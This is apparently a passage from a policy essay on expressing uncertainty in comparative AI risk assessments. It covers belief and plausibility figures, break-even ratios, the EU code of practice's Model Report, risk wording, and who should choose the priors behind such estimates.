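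The values of the other five elements do not affect which doubt is more important. If K is their product, overall confidence is K × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68K without the first doubt and K × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54K without the second, so removing the first doubt raises confidence more for any K above zero. A safety team could therefore decide to investigate monitoring first even if it did not know whether overall confidence was 17% or 40%.

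### Reporting belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a statement, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For example, suppose a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, because only one face definitely has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden faces could have one too. Someone who assumed that the hidden faces resembled the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

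Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers could show what the experts disagree about. In one of Lohn's examples, a "concerned" group puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a "skeptical" group puts it at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same belief of 0.05% if the skeptics see substantial evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group sees almost no evidence either way.

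An assessor comparing two models should estimate belief and plausibility for the ranking itself. Separate figures for each model would probably show low belief and high plausibility for both, which would hide the ranking just as overlapping ranges do. Suppose a panel assigns 60% of the weight of evidence to "B is riskier than A" and 10% to the opposite, and leaves 30% uncommitted. The ranking then has a belief of 60% and a plausibility of 90%.

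The panel can also use the answers to check the credal set. If it has reported that B is riskier under every admissible prior, the 10% must come from something the set omits, such as a suspicion that attackers prefer A. The panel should then either widen the set or explain why it left the suspicion out.

Lohn acknowledges that the proposal has drawbacks. Experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. Different rules for combining their answers can also give very different results. If one expert puts 15% of the evidence behind a catastrophe and another puts 20%, and both count the rest against it, one common rule gives a plausibility of 4.2% and another gives 32%. A report that combines experts' answers should therefore name the rule it used.

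### What the EU requires

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to report some of this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing one of the most advanced models. It has to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be as simple as the word "moderate". The report also has to include:

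- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities drawn out as fully as possible

A break-even ratio fits naturally in the second item. A developer that relies on A being no riskier than B could write that its justification fails if an attempt becomes 1.5 times as likely with A. The developer has to update its report if such a condition is met, so it would know from the ratio what to monitor after release. The last item is itself a comparison, and it is fairly easy to make robust because both sides involve the same model and many of the same unknowns.

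The safety margin must account for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that stop working, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The Code does not require a credal set, the names of those who chose the inputs, or a list of the comparisons that a developer could not make, but a developer could add these. The public gets at most a summary of the full report sent to the AI Office, so the range of levels should appear in both.

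### "Safer" and "safe"

Critics may object that readers will take any favourable comparison to mean that a system is safe, whatever caveats the report includes. Some evidence supports this worry. Patt and Dessai (2005), in *Communiquer sur l'incertitude*, surveyed climate experts, drew on a similar survey of students, and concluded that the IPCC's wording at the time left room for biased and inconsistent responses. The IPCC's 2010 guidance warns that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, although the two are the same.

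Wording can reduce the problem. Barrett and colleagues advise stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of avoiding it, since positive wording may encourage people to take risks. A report following that advice would say "B is riskier than A" rather than "A is safer than B". The IPCC guidance suggests giving both forms, so a report would say that B's risk is 1.5 to 3 times A's and that A's is a third to two thirds of B's. Either approach works better if the same sentence gives the range of risk levels.

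Developers can also test whether readers understand the comparative conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend formal trials of the charts and summaries in a safety case, with their designers kept out of the feedback. A developer could show its summary to people like its board members and ask whether, according to it, A is safe enough to release. If many answer yes, the summary needs rewriting.

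Leaving the comparison out would not help, because readers who saw only the two overlapping ranges might audit the wrong model first.

### Who chooses the priors

A developer that chooses its own credal set can usually get the result it wants. It can leave out priors that spoil a favourable ranking, but adding priors can be just as effective. Suppose the developer of B doesn't want to admit that B is riskier than A. It could add a prior under which an attempt is twice as likely with A. The pair would then be unranked, and the developer could truthfully say that its analysis had not shown B to be riskier. Adding priors looks like caution, so reviewers should be as suspicious of a set that is too wide as of one that is too narrow.

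Publishing the break-even ratio limits what either trick can achieve, because readers can judge the ratio without accepting the developer's set of priors. Fixing the set before anyone sees the test results also helps. The IPCC guidance suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Panel members could write down their priors before discussion in the same way, and the panel could publish those original versions.

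Outsiders should also have a say, and Barrett and colleagues want them to look for flaws in the company's safety case. Barrett and colleagues also tested a panel of language models in place of human experts, partly because others could then reproduce the results. But whoever runs such a panel still picks the models and writes the questions, and the IPCC cites research suggesting that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident.

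The EU's Code normally requires evaluations by people who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. But these evaluators test the model and do not choose the assumptions behind the risk estimate. The Code also waives their involvement for a "similarly safe or safer" model, so a developer that relies on a comparison faces less outside scrutiny. The AI Office could compensate by choosing the reference model itself and asking an independent panel to set the range of admissible priors.
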